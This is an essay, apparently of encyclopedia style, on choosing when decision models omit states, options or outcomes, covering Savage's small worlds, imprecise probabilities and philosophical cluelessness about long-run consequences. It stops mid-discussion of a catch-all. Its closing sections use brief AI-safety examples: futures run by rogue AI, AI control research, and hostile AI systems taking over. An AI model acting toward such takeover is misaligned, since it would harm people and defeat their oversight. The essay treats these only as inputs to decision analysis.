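# Acting when the choice hinges on outcomes left out of the model

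## What a decision model contains and what it leaves out

A decision model is a simplified description of a choice. It lists the options open to an agent, the ways the world might turn out and the result of each option in each case, usually with numbers for how likely each case is and how good each result is. Economists, engineers and philosophers use such models to recommend actions, predict them and judge them afterwards. Every decision model leaves things out. Most gaps do no harm, because filling them would not change which option ranks highest. Sometimes it would, and then the agent cannot rely on the model alone. What the agent, human or artificial, should do in that case depends on what is missing.

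### The decision table

A decision model is usually set out as a decision table, with a row for each option and a column for each state. A state is a condition that affects how the options turn out but that the agent does not control. Each cell holds the outcome of one option in one state. Thoma's *Decision Theory* describes someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. The person thinks the boat is as likely as not to be seaworthy, and gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much they value it.

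| Option | Boat seaworthy (probability 0.5) | Boat not seaworthy (probability 0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 200 (no storm damage) | 20 (storm damage) | 110 |
| Stay in home town | 100 (life as usual) | 100 (life as usual) | 100 |

The expected value of an option is the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. For the boat, that is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. Under standard decision theory, the agent should choose an option with the highest expected value, so she should go to sea.

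Her uncertainty about the boat is ordinary. The table has a column for each possibility, and anything she learns about the hull changes a number already in the table. She can also work out how far off her estimate can be before she should choose differently. The boat remains the better choice as long as the probability that it is seaworthy exceeds four ninths, about 44 per cent.

The table still leaves out far too much. Thoma points out that the would-be sailor also cares whether she will have enough money for the year, so a year afloat with enough money and a year afloat without it are different outcomes. Very few real tables would satisfy the rule Thoma attributes to the philosopher James Joyce, under which an outcome needs more detail whenever the agent would rather have it with some further circumstance than without it.

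### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, gave the decision table its modern form and saw where it has difficulties. In his example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must break a sixth, possibly rotten, into the bowl, break it into a saucer for inspection, or throw it away. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, Savage answered, there are four states, because the egg may be good or rotten under either answer to that question. If a ruined omelette would force a new decision about breakfast, the list of options should also include "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast".

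Each repair enlarges the table, and the method has no rule for when the cook should stop. Savage called the limit of this process the grand world, a description that leaves out nothing relevant. In it, a person makes a single decision now about how to live, covering every contingency. He thought the demand to decide this way "utterly ridiculous", since nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess like that. Any model that someone can actually fill in is instead a small world, a description coarse enough to handle.

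Savage built a small world by ignoring distinctions between states. If a cook cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state of the small world that covers 2,048 states of the dozen. Savage treated deleting states as a different operation, which he thought might be useful when the person regards them as virtually impossible.

An outcome that a small world treats as fixed can be a gamble in the grand world, because the small world ignores some distinctions. Savage imagined a man called Jones who must choose between a sedan, a convertible and the thousand dollars that either would cost. The simplest analysis treats each option as a sure enjoyment. But the convertible makes up for its fragility only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and he would want neither car if illness in the family were about to bring a financial emergency.

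A small world can even yield the wrong probabilities. Suppose two states are equally likely, and winning a car is worth 3 units in one and 1 unit in the other. If the small world treats the car as the same prize in both, the agent's bets will look like those of someone who thinks the high-value state is 75 per cent likely, because 0.5 × 3 is three quarters of the total 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1. Her choices may be consistent, but the probabilities inferred from them still mix how likely each state is with how much the car is worth in it. Savage thought this was unlikely to fool people, but he admitted that he had no practical test for it that did not refer to the grand world, and called that "ground for caution".

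On Thoma's account, Joyce holds that an agent may reasonably rely on a small world to the extent that she is justified in believing the grand-world problem would have the same solution. Thoma adds that an agent might sometimes use the small world even if she expects a different solution, provided the two are close and deliberating takes a lot of time or effort. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, is stricter. Savage's axioms require only that decisions be consistent with one another, and on Binmore's reading an agent may use them only after checking her judgements against every piece of information she might later receive. She can do that only in a small world, and Binmore complains that Savage's later followers kept the axioms but forgot this restriction. This goes slightly beyond Savage's text, in which Savage ridicules the idea of planning one's whole life. But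 Savage did concede that he could not formulate criteria for selecting small worlds, and that the selection may depend on judgement and experience.

### A missing state, a missing option, a coarse outcome

Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, observes that decision theorists have mostly responded to severe uncertainty by changing the beliefs, the utilities or the rule for choosing, while assuming that someone has already listed every relevant action and contingency. These lists can be wrong in different ways that require different repairs.

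A decision model may leave out a state, along with the outcomes that belong to it. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), describe a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat. The tenant's table has one column for a higher rent and another for the same or a lower rent, but none for the landlord selling the flat, which would leave the tenant homeless. The tenant can express uncertainty about the rent by giving the two columns probabilities of, perhaps, 60 and 40 per cent. These already add up to 100 per cent, so anyone who takes the table literally has given a sale probability zero without ever considering it.

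de Canson, in *On Algebra Relativisation*, shows how strange this is with a filmgoer who can name only two genres, thriller and comedy. Read literally, the model would have that person bet their life that tonight's film is one or the other. What someone can name and what they take to be possible are different things, and in de Canson's view only the latter should guide a decision. The natural repair is a catch-all, a single entry for "something else". Giving it a probability is not especially hard: scientists often believe that the right theory of their subject is one nobody has yet formulated. The utilities are harder, though some formal models do give the catch-all a value.

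The tenant's problem is unawareness, which means not having thought of a possibility or having only a coarse idea of it. For Steele and Stefánsson, an agent is unaware of a possibility if she could not bring it into the decision without more evidence or reflection. This covers both the early industrialists, who had no notion of a global greenhouse effect, and someone who forgets about health when choosing a career.

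A model may also leave out an option. Steele and Stefánsson's other main example is a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She compares releasing a moth that may eat it with continuing to uproot it by hand, and never thinks of a targeted chemical treatment. Better information about the states would not help her, because she could know for certain what the moth will do and still overlook the best option. If she maximises expected value, the omission matters only when the missing option has a higher expected value than every option on her list, since adding an option doesn't change the expected values of the others. Under some other rules, such as minimax regret, adding an option can change how the others rank, even if it isn't chosen.

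An outcome may also be described too coarsely to value. The tenant has a cell for "buy, and rents go up", but the value of that outcome depends on the interest rate on the loan. Suppose it is worth 80 if rates hold and 20 if they rise, and the chance of a rise is 30 per cent. A tenant who knows this faces ordinary uncertainty and enters the weighted average, 62. One who has never thought about interest rates may well enter 80, and estimating the rent probabilities more carefully won't correct that mistake.

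Modellers may deliberately use coarse categories because scientists can assess the chances of two broad categories more credibly than those of many narrow ones. Helgeson discusses a stylised study of Boston's water supply that divides future climates into those in which the reservoirs meet demand with at least 95 per cent reliability and those in which they do not. The second category covers everything from a slight shortfall to a severe one, so no single reliability figure describes it.

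### When an omission decides the ranking

A decision model can leave out even a major consideration and still lead to a good choice. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who made the decision did not consider its effect on the climate. Some people at the time saw imported coal as a viable alternative. Steele and Stefánsson argue that the decision was right anyway, although those who made it were unaware of one of the best reasons for it. Considering the climate would only have strengthened the case for hydropower.

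A little algebra shows when the lead disappears. Let q be the probability that something outside the model happens. The expected value of each option is then a weighted average of its value inside the model, with weight 1 − q, and its value outside, with weight q. Subtract B's average from A's:

EV(A) − EV(B) = (1 − q) × (modelled difference) + q × (unmodelled difference)

Suppose A leads B by 2 inside the model, and the probability q of an outcome outside the model is 0.05. The modelled part contributes 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 to A's expected lead. For B to be better overall, A must be worse than B by more than 38 outside the model, because 0.05 × 38 = 1.9. This threshold is nineteen times the modelled lead, and it falls quickly as q rises.

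| Probability q of something outside the model | A's modelled lead | The ranking flips if A is worse outside the model by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 198 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 38 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 |

For the sailor, whose lead is 10, the threshold at q = 0.05 is 190, slightly more than the difference of 180 between her best and worst outcomes afloat. A spoiled holiday would not be bad enough to reach that threshold, but drowning presumably would.

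The formula uses the same q for both options, although a novel option may well have more unlisted outcomes than a familiar one. Releasing an insect into a new country, for example, can lead to unlisted outcomes in more ways than pulling up cactus by hand. A single q still works if a state counts as outside the model whenever at least one of the two options would have an unlisted outcome there. The unmodelled difference then compares A with B across all those states, including the ones where only A has an unlisted outcome.

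Since only differences between the options matter, leaving out something that affects both equally does not change the choice. A financial crash that would cost the sailor the same whether she went to sea or stayed at home lowers both expected values by the same amount, however likely or severe it is. The same idea underlies Savage's sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to occur, the choice between them should not depend on what those consequences are. However, the effects must be the same under both options. A hard winter at home would happen whichever option she took, but she would have to endure it only if she stayed.

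Many people's choices break the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, yet would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Adding yellow increases the chance of winning both bets by the same amount, but the preference reverses. No single probability function, meaning one complete assignment of probabilities, fits this pattern, because the first choice requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires blue to be more likely than red. Some later experiments suggest that the pattern is rarer than once thought. Still, it is partly why some philosophers no longer assume that a reasonable person's beliefs always fit one probability function.

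### Beliefs too vague for a single probability

That assumption is especially doubtful for outcomes outside the model. The threshold of 38 helps an agent who can estimate roughly how A and B would compare on those outcomes, but an agent who has no idea what the outcomes are would have to make the estimate up.

The alternative is to represent her beliefs by a set of probability functions, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called a representor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. Each option then has an expected value for each function, so the agent needs a rule for comparing sets of values. Under the maximality rule, she may choose an option unless some other option has a higher expected value on every function.

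*Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) describes a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28 and 70 per cent. One option is a gamble that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and the other pays 2.35 either way. The gamble's expected value ranges from 1.12 to 2.80. It exceeds the sure payment only if the probability of heads is above about 59 per cent, so the rule permits both options. If the gamble instead pays 0.5 on heads and 3 on tails, its expected value is at most 2.30, and only the sure payment is permissible.

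The rule compares expected values under each probability function separately, so it can exclude an option even when its range of expected values overlaps with another's. A bet that pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails has expected values from 0.93 to 2.78, almost the same range as the bet that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. But the second bet has a higher expected value at every probability of heads in the interval, though only by 0.02 at the top, so the rule excludes the first.

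Having two permissible options is also different from being indifferent between them. Indifference ends as soon as one option improves slightly. But if the sure payment rises from 2.35 to 2.45, the gamble paying 4 on heads is still better on some functions and worse on others, so the agent may still take either.

Critics find the maximality rule too permissive. Suppose the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and someone offers the agent two bets in turn. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, but an agent who applies the rule to each bet separately may turn both down. If she treats the pair as a single plan, as Savage recommended for linked decisions, the rule doesn't allow her to decline both, because accepting both is better under every probability function. A more cautious rule is to choose the option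 whose lowest expected value is highest. For Troffaes's coin, that is the sure payment, whatever the gamble might bring at the favourable end of the range. Troffaes doubts that anyone can identify a single right rule.

As before, option A has a modelled lead of 2 over B, and q is still 0.05. If the representor contains one function on which A is worse than B by 60 outside the model and another on which A is better by 20, A's overall lead is 1.9 − 3 = −1.1 on the first and 1.9 + 1 = 2.9 on the second, so the maximality rule permits both options. Modelling the listed states more precisely will not change that unless it greatly increases the modelled lead. To rule out B, the agent needs grounds for discarding every function on which A is worse by 38 or more outside the model.

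## Arguments that unforeseeable consequences decide which act is best

Almost every act has effects long after anyone can foresee them, and a decision model lists very few of those effects. Some philosophers conclude that the unlisted effects decide which act is best. An agent who cares about consequences would then be clueless, meaning that she would have no justified view on which of two acts has the better total consequences. The worry is most acute for consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which an act's consequences alone make it right or wrong. But any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, as Greaves (2016) notes in *Cluelessness*, so the problem also arises for other theories.

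### Lenman's argument

James Lenman gave the problem its best-known form in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Shiller quotes its central story in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit named Richard raids a village and on a whim spares a pregnant woman named Angie. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's mercy eventually leads to the suffering of Hitler's victims.

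Richard did not need to be especially unlucky to spare an ancestor of Hitler. Hitler has about 2¹⁰⁰ lines of descent from people of Angie's generation, far more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must appear in his family tree many times. As Shiller points out, most people of that era who had any descendants in the twentieth century were ancestors of Hitler.

Far smaller acts can also change who exists. In Greaves's example, someone stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys home, which delays or hurries other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. The resulting child will live a different life from the one who would otherwise have existed, and will in turn affect who else meets and has children.

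MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) divide the argument into nine steps, which come down to these:

1. Many important acts change who will exist, and a great many trivial acts do so indirectly.
2. The effects of these acts are massive, and nobody can trace them.
3. The foreseeable effects are therefore "a drop in the ocean" of the total.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
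5. So if consequentialism is true, it is almost impossible to tell whether such acts are right. They include Hitler's launching of the Holocaust, which changed who later existed on an enormous scale.
6. But anyone can tell that Hitler acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

Some critics reject only the last inference. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, holds that the argument should trouble consequentialists no more than general scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in an external world. Richard Chappell's essay, also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, makes the related point that what matters is a separate question from whether anyone can reliably track it. These replies may save consequentialism as a theory, but they don't help an agent who has to choose between two acts.

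### Whether the effects last

Step 2 has had opponents for over a century. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that the effects of an act might diminish over time until they hardly mattered, and J. J. C. Smart later compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves thinks the facts about conception refute this. The difference between what one child does in a lifetime and what another would have done usually matters more than helping one old lady across the road, and the number of people whose identities are changed grows with each generation.

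Shiller defends a version of Moore's idea that relies on chance. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle doesn't change the probability of drawing any particular card afterwards. If history contains enough genuinely random events, the generations between Richard and Hitler shuffle the possibilities similarly. Sparing Angie made Hitler himself possible, but it may hardly have changed the probability that someone like him would appear. The argument works only if nature is indeterministic, which physics has not settled. It also covers only routine acts, whose possible futures resemble a random sample of all the futures that were open before. This may not be true of an act that someone chooses because it will push history in one direction.

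In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) argues against step 4 instead. To compare helping the old lady with going to the pub, there has to be a fact about everything that would have followed from going to the pub. But if a coin toss is a matter of chance, it isn't true that the coin would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails. Determinism doesn't help much, because "going to the pub" could mean walking in a millisecond earlier or later, and different children could be born as a result. If Hájek is right, there is often no hidden fact for the agent to be clueless about. This is a more serious problem than cluelessness for the consequentialism Lenman attacked, which needs such facts. Hájek considers judging acts by probabilities as a possible solution, an approach several of Lenman's other critics had already taken.

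### Cancelling in fact and cancelling in expectation

The unforeseeable effects of an act can outweigh its foreseeable ones even when most of them cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse. Most of them cancel, but the total is still on average about 80 units away from zero. If the act also has a foreseeable benefit of one unit, the chance that it is better overall is only about 50.4 per cent. The average distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects, so a million effects would leave an average of about 800. Greaves uses the theory of random walks to make this point, and she accepts that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will actually have better total consequences than another.

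She argues that the agent can still be guided by expected values. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an exact counterpart in which walking past her leads to one. If each story has probability p and the dictator would do harm D, the two stories together contribute −pD + pD = 0 to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping, however large D is. If all the unforeseeable effects come in such pairs, only the foreseeable ones affect how the two acts rank.

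This reply needs some form of the principle of indifference, under which an agent must give equal probability to possibilities when her evidence favours none of them over the others. Lenman rejects the principle, as many philosophers do, because it can contradict itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf on which every cover is a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten separate colours.

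In Greaves's view, this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Analysts of medical trials often start from probabilities that favour no hypothesis, and anyone who gave up all such reasoning would have no grounds for believing the analysts' conclusions. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction, but she thinks the principle clearly applies to the matched stories about the old lady. Mason's *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) is more pessimistic about the principle but equally opposed to Lenman's argument. Mason thinks the principle has no independent defence, but that practical rationality as a whole depends on it, so giving it up would undermine far more than consequentialism.

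Another reply is that known reasons count just as much whatever else is at stake. As MIT OpenCourseWare put it, a human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives may depend on the same act. That is true, but it settles the choice only if the unknown effects add nothing to the expected difference in value between the acts. If the agent has some reason to think those effects favour the other act, they can outweigh the known benefit without making it less valuable.

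### Reasons that point both ways

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's simple cluelessness and thinks the problem is solved for them. In complex cluelessness, by contrast, the agent has some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

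Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because it saves young children. One evaluator, GiveWell, estimated in 2018 that saving a child under five cost about $4,500 on average. That calculation includes the benefit to the child but not the effects on everyone else, some of which come from changes in population size.

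It is uncertain even whether saving children's lives makes the population larger or smaller, because parents may have fewer children when fewer die. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, cites many studies in which lower fertility offsets the lives saved, and others in which each death averted reduces births by less than one. The Gates Foundation holds that saving children now leads to a smaller population. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good. More people put more strain on resources and wildlife, but they may also produce more inventions, and some philosophers think additional happy lives are good in themselves.

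These two uncertainties can be combined in a simple formula. Let f be the number of births that parents forgo for each child saved, so that saving one child changes the population by 1 − f. Let v be the effect of one additional person on everyone else, counting the benefit to the saved child as 1. The total value of saving the child is then 1 + (1 − f)v. The results for some invented values of f and v are as follows.

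| Births forgone per child saved (f) | An extra person harms others (v = −3) | An extra person benefits others (v = +3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (population grows) | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 (population shrinks) | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The total could be negative for two opposite reasons, either because the nets add people to a crowded world or because they reduce the population of a world that needs more people. Better evidence about fertility alone would not tell the donor whether the effect on everyone else is good or bad. The exception is if births fall by exactly one per child saved, because the extra term would then be zero.

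The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because the arguments that the world is overpopulated aren't symmetrical with the arguments that it is underpopulated, and no plausible principle requires assigning equal probabilities whenever the arguments are inconclusive. Greaves also mentions the worry that foreign charities providing health care may weaken the political pressure on governments to provide it themselves.

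Philosophers disagree about where simple cases end and complex ones begin. Yim's *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects the distinction and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Greaves finds the complex structure in choices about going to war, taking a job, having children and giving up caffeine. Yet most people make everyday decisions like these with a little arbitrariness and no great distress. Greaves suggests that either donors who feel paralysed are overreacting or her three conditions don't fully explain what troubles them.

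One way to describe the donor's state of mind is with a representor, a set of probability functions, whose members disagree about which act has the higher expected value. Under the maximality rule, either act is then permissible. Greaves finds this too comfortable, because the donor could simply pick one and think no more about it, like someone choosing between two equally good options. She tentatively prefers an account on which it is indeterminate whether each act is permissible.

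### Mogensen's challenge to charity rankings

Mogensen builds on this example to argue that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with the resources they give, cannot easily justify some of their best-known recommendations. For example, the philosopher Peter Singer uses the Make-A-Wish Foundation to argue that people should give where they do the most good. The foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. For roughly that amount, a donor could save a young child's life and have some money left over.

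The argument has three premises. The first is that nearly all of the difference in expected value between two acts comes from their possible effects on the distant future. Nick Bostrom has estimated that cutting the risk of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, even on cautious assumptions about the size of the future population. Bednets presumably raise or lower that risk by some tiny amount, because they affect population, the environment or the pace of invention. The second premise is that evidence about such effects is so poor that a reasonable representor includes at least one probability function on which Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value. The third is that the maximality rule is too plausible to dismiss. Together, the premises imply that a donor who cares only about doing good need not prefer either the nets or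 the wish.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues put illustrative numbers on the case in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025). Saving the child is worth 10 and granting the wish 1. The effect on future generations is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 30 per cent if the donor pays for the wish, but could be anything from 30 to 80 per cent if she pays for nets. The wish then has an expected value of 6, while the expected value of the nets could be anywhere from 15 down to −60. The nets become the worse choice once the probability passes 36 per cent, so an increase of six percentage points is enough to cancel the advantage of saving a life.

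Each premise has opponents. One can reject the first by heavily discounting benefits merely because they lie in the future, though few philosophers accept that kind of discounting. One can also reject it by treating very small probabilities as zero. But a donor who did that would have to know whether her gift's effect on extinction risk is above or below the cut-off, and people cannot make such fine distinctions.

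The philosopher John Broome advises sticking with expected value and doing one's best with the probabilities, which amounts to rejecting the second premise. But the choice can then depend on whether the donor happens to write down a probability of 10⁻¹⁴ or 10⁻¹⁶. Mogensen concedes that he cannot prove that a rational donor's representor must be so wide, and he bases that step largely on intuition.

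Opponents of the third premise can adopt a stricter rule, under which an option is permissible only if it has the highest expected value on at least one function. With only the nets and the wish to choose from, this makes no difference. It can matter once the donor considers a third charity. Suppose family planning does well whenever nets do badly because of population growth:

| Donation | Expected value if population growth is harmful | Expected value if it is beneficial |
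|---|---|---|
| Bednets | −10 | 20 |
| Family planning | 20 | −10 |
| Wishes | 1 | 1 |

Granting wishes is not the best option in either column, so the stricter rule excludes it. The maximality rule allows it because no single alternative does better in both columns. Mogensen doubts that any family planning programme has such dependable effects. But if one did, a donor who could split her gift evenly between it and the nets would get 5 in both columns. The maximality rule would then exclude granting wishes too, which means it looked permissible only because the table omitted the split gift.

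Kollin and colleagues keep the representor but reject the calculation's assumption that a choice must reflect the effects on everyone. They propose bracketing, which roughly means setting aside the beneficiaries for whom the agent is clueless and choosing on behalf of the rest. In the donation case, the donor would ignore future generations and save the child. Their numbers need a small change for this to work. The nets never reduce the chance that resources run out, so future generations can only lose from them, and the donor isn't clueless about that group. She would be if the range began at 20 per cent instead of 30. Bracketing can also rank A above B, B above C and C above A, so its defenders need an extra rule for sequences of choices to stop an agent from trading value away for nothing.

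Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual charity rankings are correct, but he cannot find a decision theory that supports them while taking both the long run and the depth of our uncertainty seriously. He also doesn't think donors can avoid this problem by giving to projects that aim directly at the long run, because we also lack good evidence that those projects achieve their ultimate aims.

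### Ignoring the long run in ordinary choices

If long-run effects dominate everything, even getting out of bed is a hard choice, because an early riser might get more done, and that might influence people who go on to shape the future. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, draw two difficulties from this. It is unclear how a rational person should act at all, and working out what to do on a single morning would take years of modelling. Gathering more evidence first doesn't solve the problem, because that is also an act with unknown long-run effects.

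They don't think Greaves's matched stories cover such cases, because there are specific reasons to expect an early start to have some effects and not others. They don't think representors help either. They object that a permissive rule would make spending the day poisoning pigeons in the park as acceptable as going to work. Kollin and colleagues answer that unattractive rules for choosing don't show that a representor misdescribes what people believe.

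Thorstad and Mogensen propose separating the question of how people should make up their minds, which they call procedural rationality, from the question of which option is best. For example, an investor might buy the shares that his evidence supports, but only because voices in his head tell him to. He has picked the right option by an irrational procedure. Thorstad and Mogensen hope that a person can also know that a procedure is sensible without knowing which option is best.

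They test the idea on three choices. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-term projects. With five hundred dollars, she should hand the decision to a better-equipped organisation if she can, and otherwise do a rough version of the same exercise. When deciding whether to get up, she should gather no evidence and think only about the near future.

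Part of the justification is effort, since nobody should spend a week of thought on a choice worth a few minutes. The other part comes from statistics, where a simple rule of thumb, or heuristic, can predict better than a complicated model. The expected error of a prediction breaks down as follows:

expected squared error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Bias is a model's tendency to be wrong in one direction, and variance is how much its predictions change when someone fits it to different data. A model of how long cars last will usually predict new cases worse if it includes the driver's weight, because the extra variable adds more error through variance than it removes by reducing bias. In tennis, simply betting on the player whose name one recognises does quite well.

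Thorstad and Mogensen list seven considerations that bear on whether to model the long run: how much time and effort the decision takes, how predictable the effects are, what is at stake, how many variables the model needs, how many extra assumptions it makes, how biased its inputs are and whether anyone can test it. Testing matters most in deciding whether to trust a heuristic. The tennis rule deserves its reputation because researchers compared its predictions with match results. Nobody has observed the effect of an early start on the distant future, so the record of a rule that ignores the long run is evidence only that it works well for near-term outcomes.

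The argument from effort is still good for ordinary choices. No model the sleeper could build in the time she has would help her predict the next thousand years, so she shouldn't try to build one. But the argument doesn't explain why she should choose by the near-term effects rather than by tossing a coin. To justify that, she needs a further premise, such as Greaves's claim that the remaining effects cancel in expectation, or a reason for bracketing them.

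### Choices made for the sake of the long run

A donor choosing between two projects cannot ignore the long run if both are meant to benefit people centuries from now. Thorstad and Mogensen accept this and think that donors with large resources can probably do better by building detailed models. Yet most of the seven considerations count against those models, because they need many variables, untested assumptions and estimated inputs, and nobody now alive can check their predictions. The main consideration in their favour is how much is at stake.

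Lower predictive error also does not guarantee a better choice. Suppose one project would make the future 100 units better than the other. An unbiased model whose estimates have a standard deviation of 300 has an expected squared error of 90,000, while assuming no difference gives a squared error of 10,000. The assumption is the better prediction, but it gives the donor no basis for choosing, and a coin toss would be right only half the time. A donor who used the noisy model would pick the right project about 63 per cent of the time if its errors followed a bell curve. If the model were also biased by 200 units against the better project, the donor would pick correctly only about 37 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

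To find out which kind of model she has, the donor would have to compare past forecasts with what happened centuries later. Simple rules face the same difficulty. DiGiovanni's *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* questions whether success on a local scale is evidence of success in the long run. Thorstad and Mogensen do think people can be reasonably confident about a few long-run questions, such as whether nuclear disarmament would change the future for the better. But that confidence rests on an argument about what nuclear weapons could do, not on any heuristic's track record.

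## The argument from possibilities no one has thought of

Greaves and Mogensen build their hard cases on effects that a donor can name but cannot weigh, such as the effect of bednets on population. An act may also have effects that nobody has thought of. Anthony DiGiovanni, a co-author of *Bracketing Cluelessness*, based an argument on such effects in a series of essays in 2025 and restated it in June 2026. He concludes that impartial altruism, the aim of doing good for everyone however distant in space or time, gives nobody a justified preference for any action over any other. That August, the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, held a week of criticism of the argument. Its page *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists about thirty of the essays written for it.

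### Three premises

Under the normative premise, someone can impartially prefer A to B because of its consequences only if she expects that an idealised version of herself, with the same evidence but able to work through every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A follows a sensible rule of thumb. DiGiovanni uses "expect" loosely. The person doesn't have to know what her idealised self would conclude, and a rough weighing of reasons will do.

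According to the conceptual premise, she can't form such an expectation if her understanding of the consequences is too coarse. She then has no grounds for thinking that her idealised self would rank A above, below or equal to B, so she can't compare the two. Under this premise, she also doesn't have to settle on a best guess anyway.

The empirical premise is that everyone is in this situation. People understand the total consequences of any two actions too coarsely to compare them. Doing nothing is also an action, so an altruist can't treat it as the safe choice.

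DiGiovanni accepts that there are impartial reasons to pay for bednets, since a child's life is at stake. He denies only that the impartial reasons favour paying for them on balance. Values that do not depend on total consequences, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide a choice.

Which premise a critic rejects makes a practical difference. If she thinks she may set aside the effects she cannot weigh, she rejects the normative premise and will probably favour helping people now. If she thinks a best guess is always available, she rejects the conceptual premise and should take into account as many speculative considerations as she can, which might lead her to very different projects.

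### Valuing a strategy with a catch-all

In DiGiovanni's method, the agent starts by listing the possibilities she has thought of, plus a catch-all for the rest. Each entry covers a huge number of possible futures, so she breaks it down into versions as specific as she can manage and gives each version a value. She can't say exactly how likely the versions are, so she calculates each strategy's expected value under every probability function in her representor. She then applies the maximality rule, which ranks one strategy above another only if the first has a higher expected value under every function.

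Many of his examples come from AI safety. In one, a project shifts 10 percentage points of probability from a future run by rogue AI to one run by benevolent people, but also 1 point from the rogue AI future to one run by malevolent people. The agent is sure of both shifts and of how the three futures rank, but she can give only rough ranges for their values.

| Who runs the future | Value | Change in probability |
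|---|---|---|
| Benevolent people | 70 to 75 | +10 points |
| Rogue AI | 40 to 65 | −11 points |
| Malevolent people | 0 to 30 | +1 point |

On the most favourable values, the project's gain is 0.10 × (75 − 40) + 0.01 × (30 − 40) = 3.4. On the least favourable, it is 0.10 × (70 − 65) + 0.01 × (0 − 65) = −0.15. The project shifts ten times as much probability in the right direction as in the wrong one, but it still doesn't rank above doing nothing under the maximality rule.

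Real projects are harder to assess, because the changes in probability are uncertain as well. DiGiovanni also models research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they are trying to. On one set of figures, the research improves the future by 0.0058 units. If a future run by benevolent people is assigned a value of 0.2 instead of 2.0, the research makes the future worse by 0.0122 units. With everything else fixed, the research makes the future worse whenever that value is below about 1.4.

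DiGiovanni calls his ranges wild guesses, and a critic can reply that better-informed guesses would be narrower. The calculations show only that wide ranges can prevent a ranking, so the wide ranges need a separate justification. He looks for one in the catch-all and in the coarseness of the listed possibilities.

### Why the catch-all has no single value

An agent could simply give the catch-all a number. DiGiovanni objects that she would have no reason to choose that number over many others, even though her ranking of the options may depend on it.

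Suppose she supports a campaign to protect the welfare of digital minds, and someone points out that the campaign could win human sympathy for hostile AI systems and so help them take over. This counts against the campaign, and it may also be evidence about what else she has missed. Say she previously thought the missing considerations were as likely to mostly favor the campaign as to mostly count against it. How far she should now move from that view depends on how people come across new considerations. The figures below are invented.

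| How considerations come to light | Chance of finding bad news if most are bad | Chance of finding bad news if most are good | Probability that most are bad, after the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find a fair sample | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Critics search mainly for bad news | 0.90 | 0.80 | 53% |
| Supporters notice bad news only when there is a lot of it | 0.40 | 0.05 | 89% |

To choose between these rows, she would need to know how people explore a space of ideas they mostly haven't seen. Even the direction of the change is uncertain. The discovery takes one bad possibility out of the catch-all, which makes the rest look better than before.

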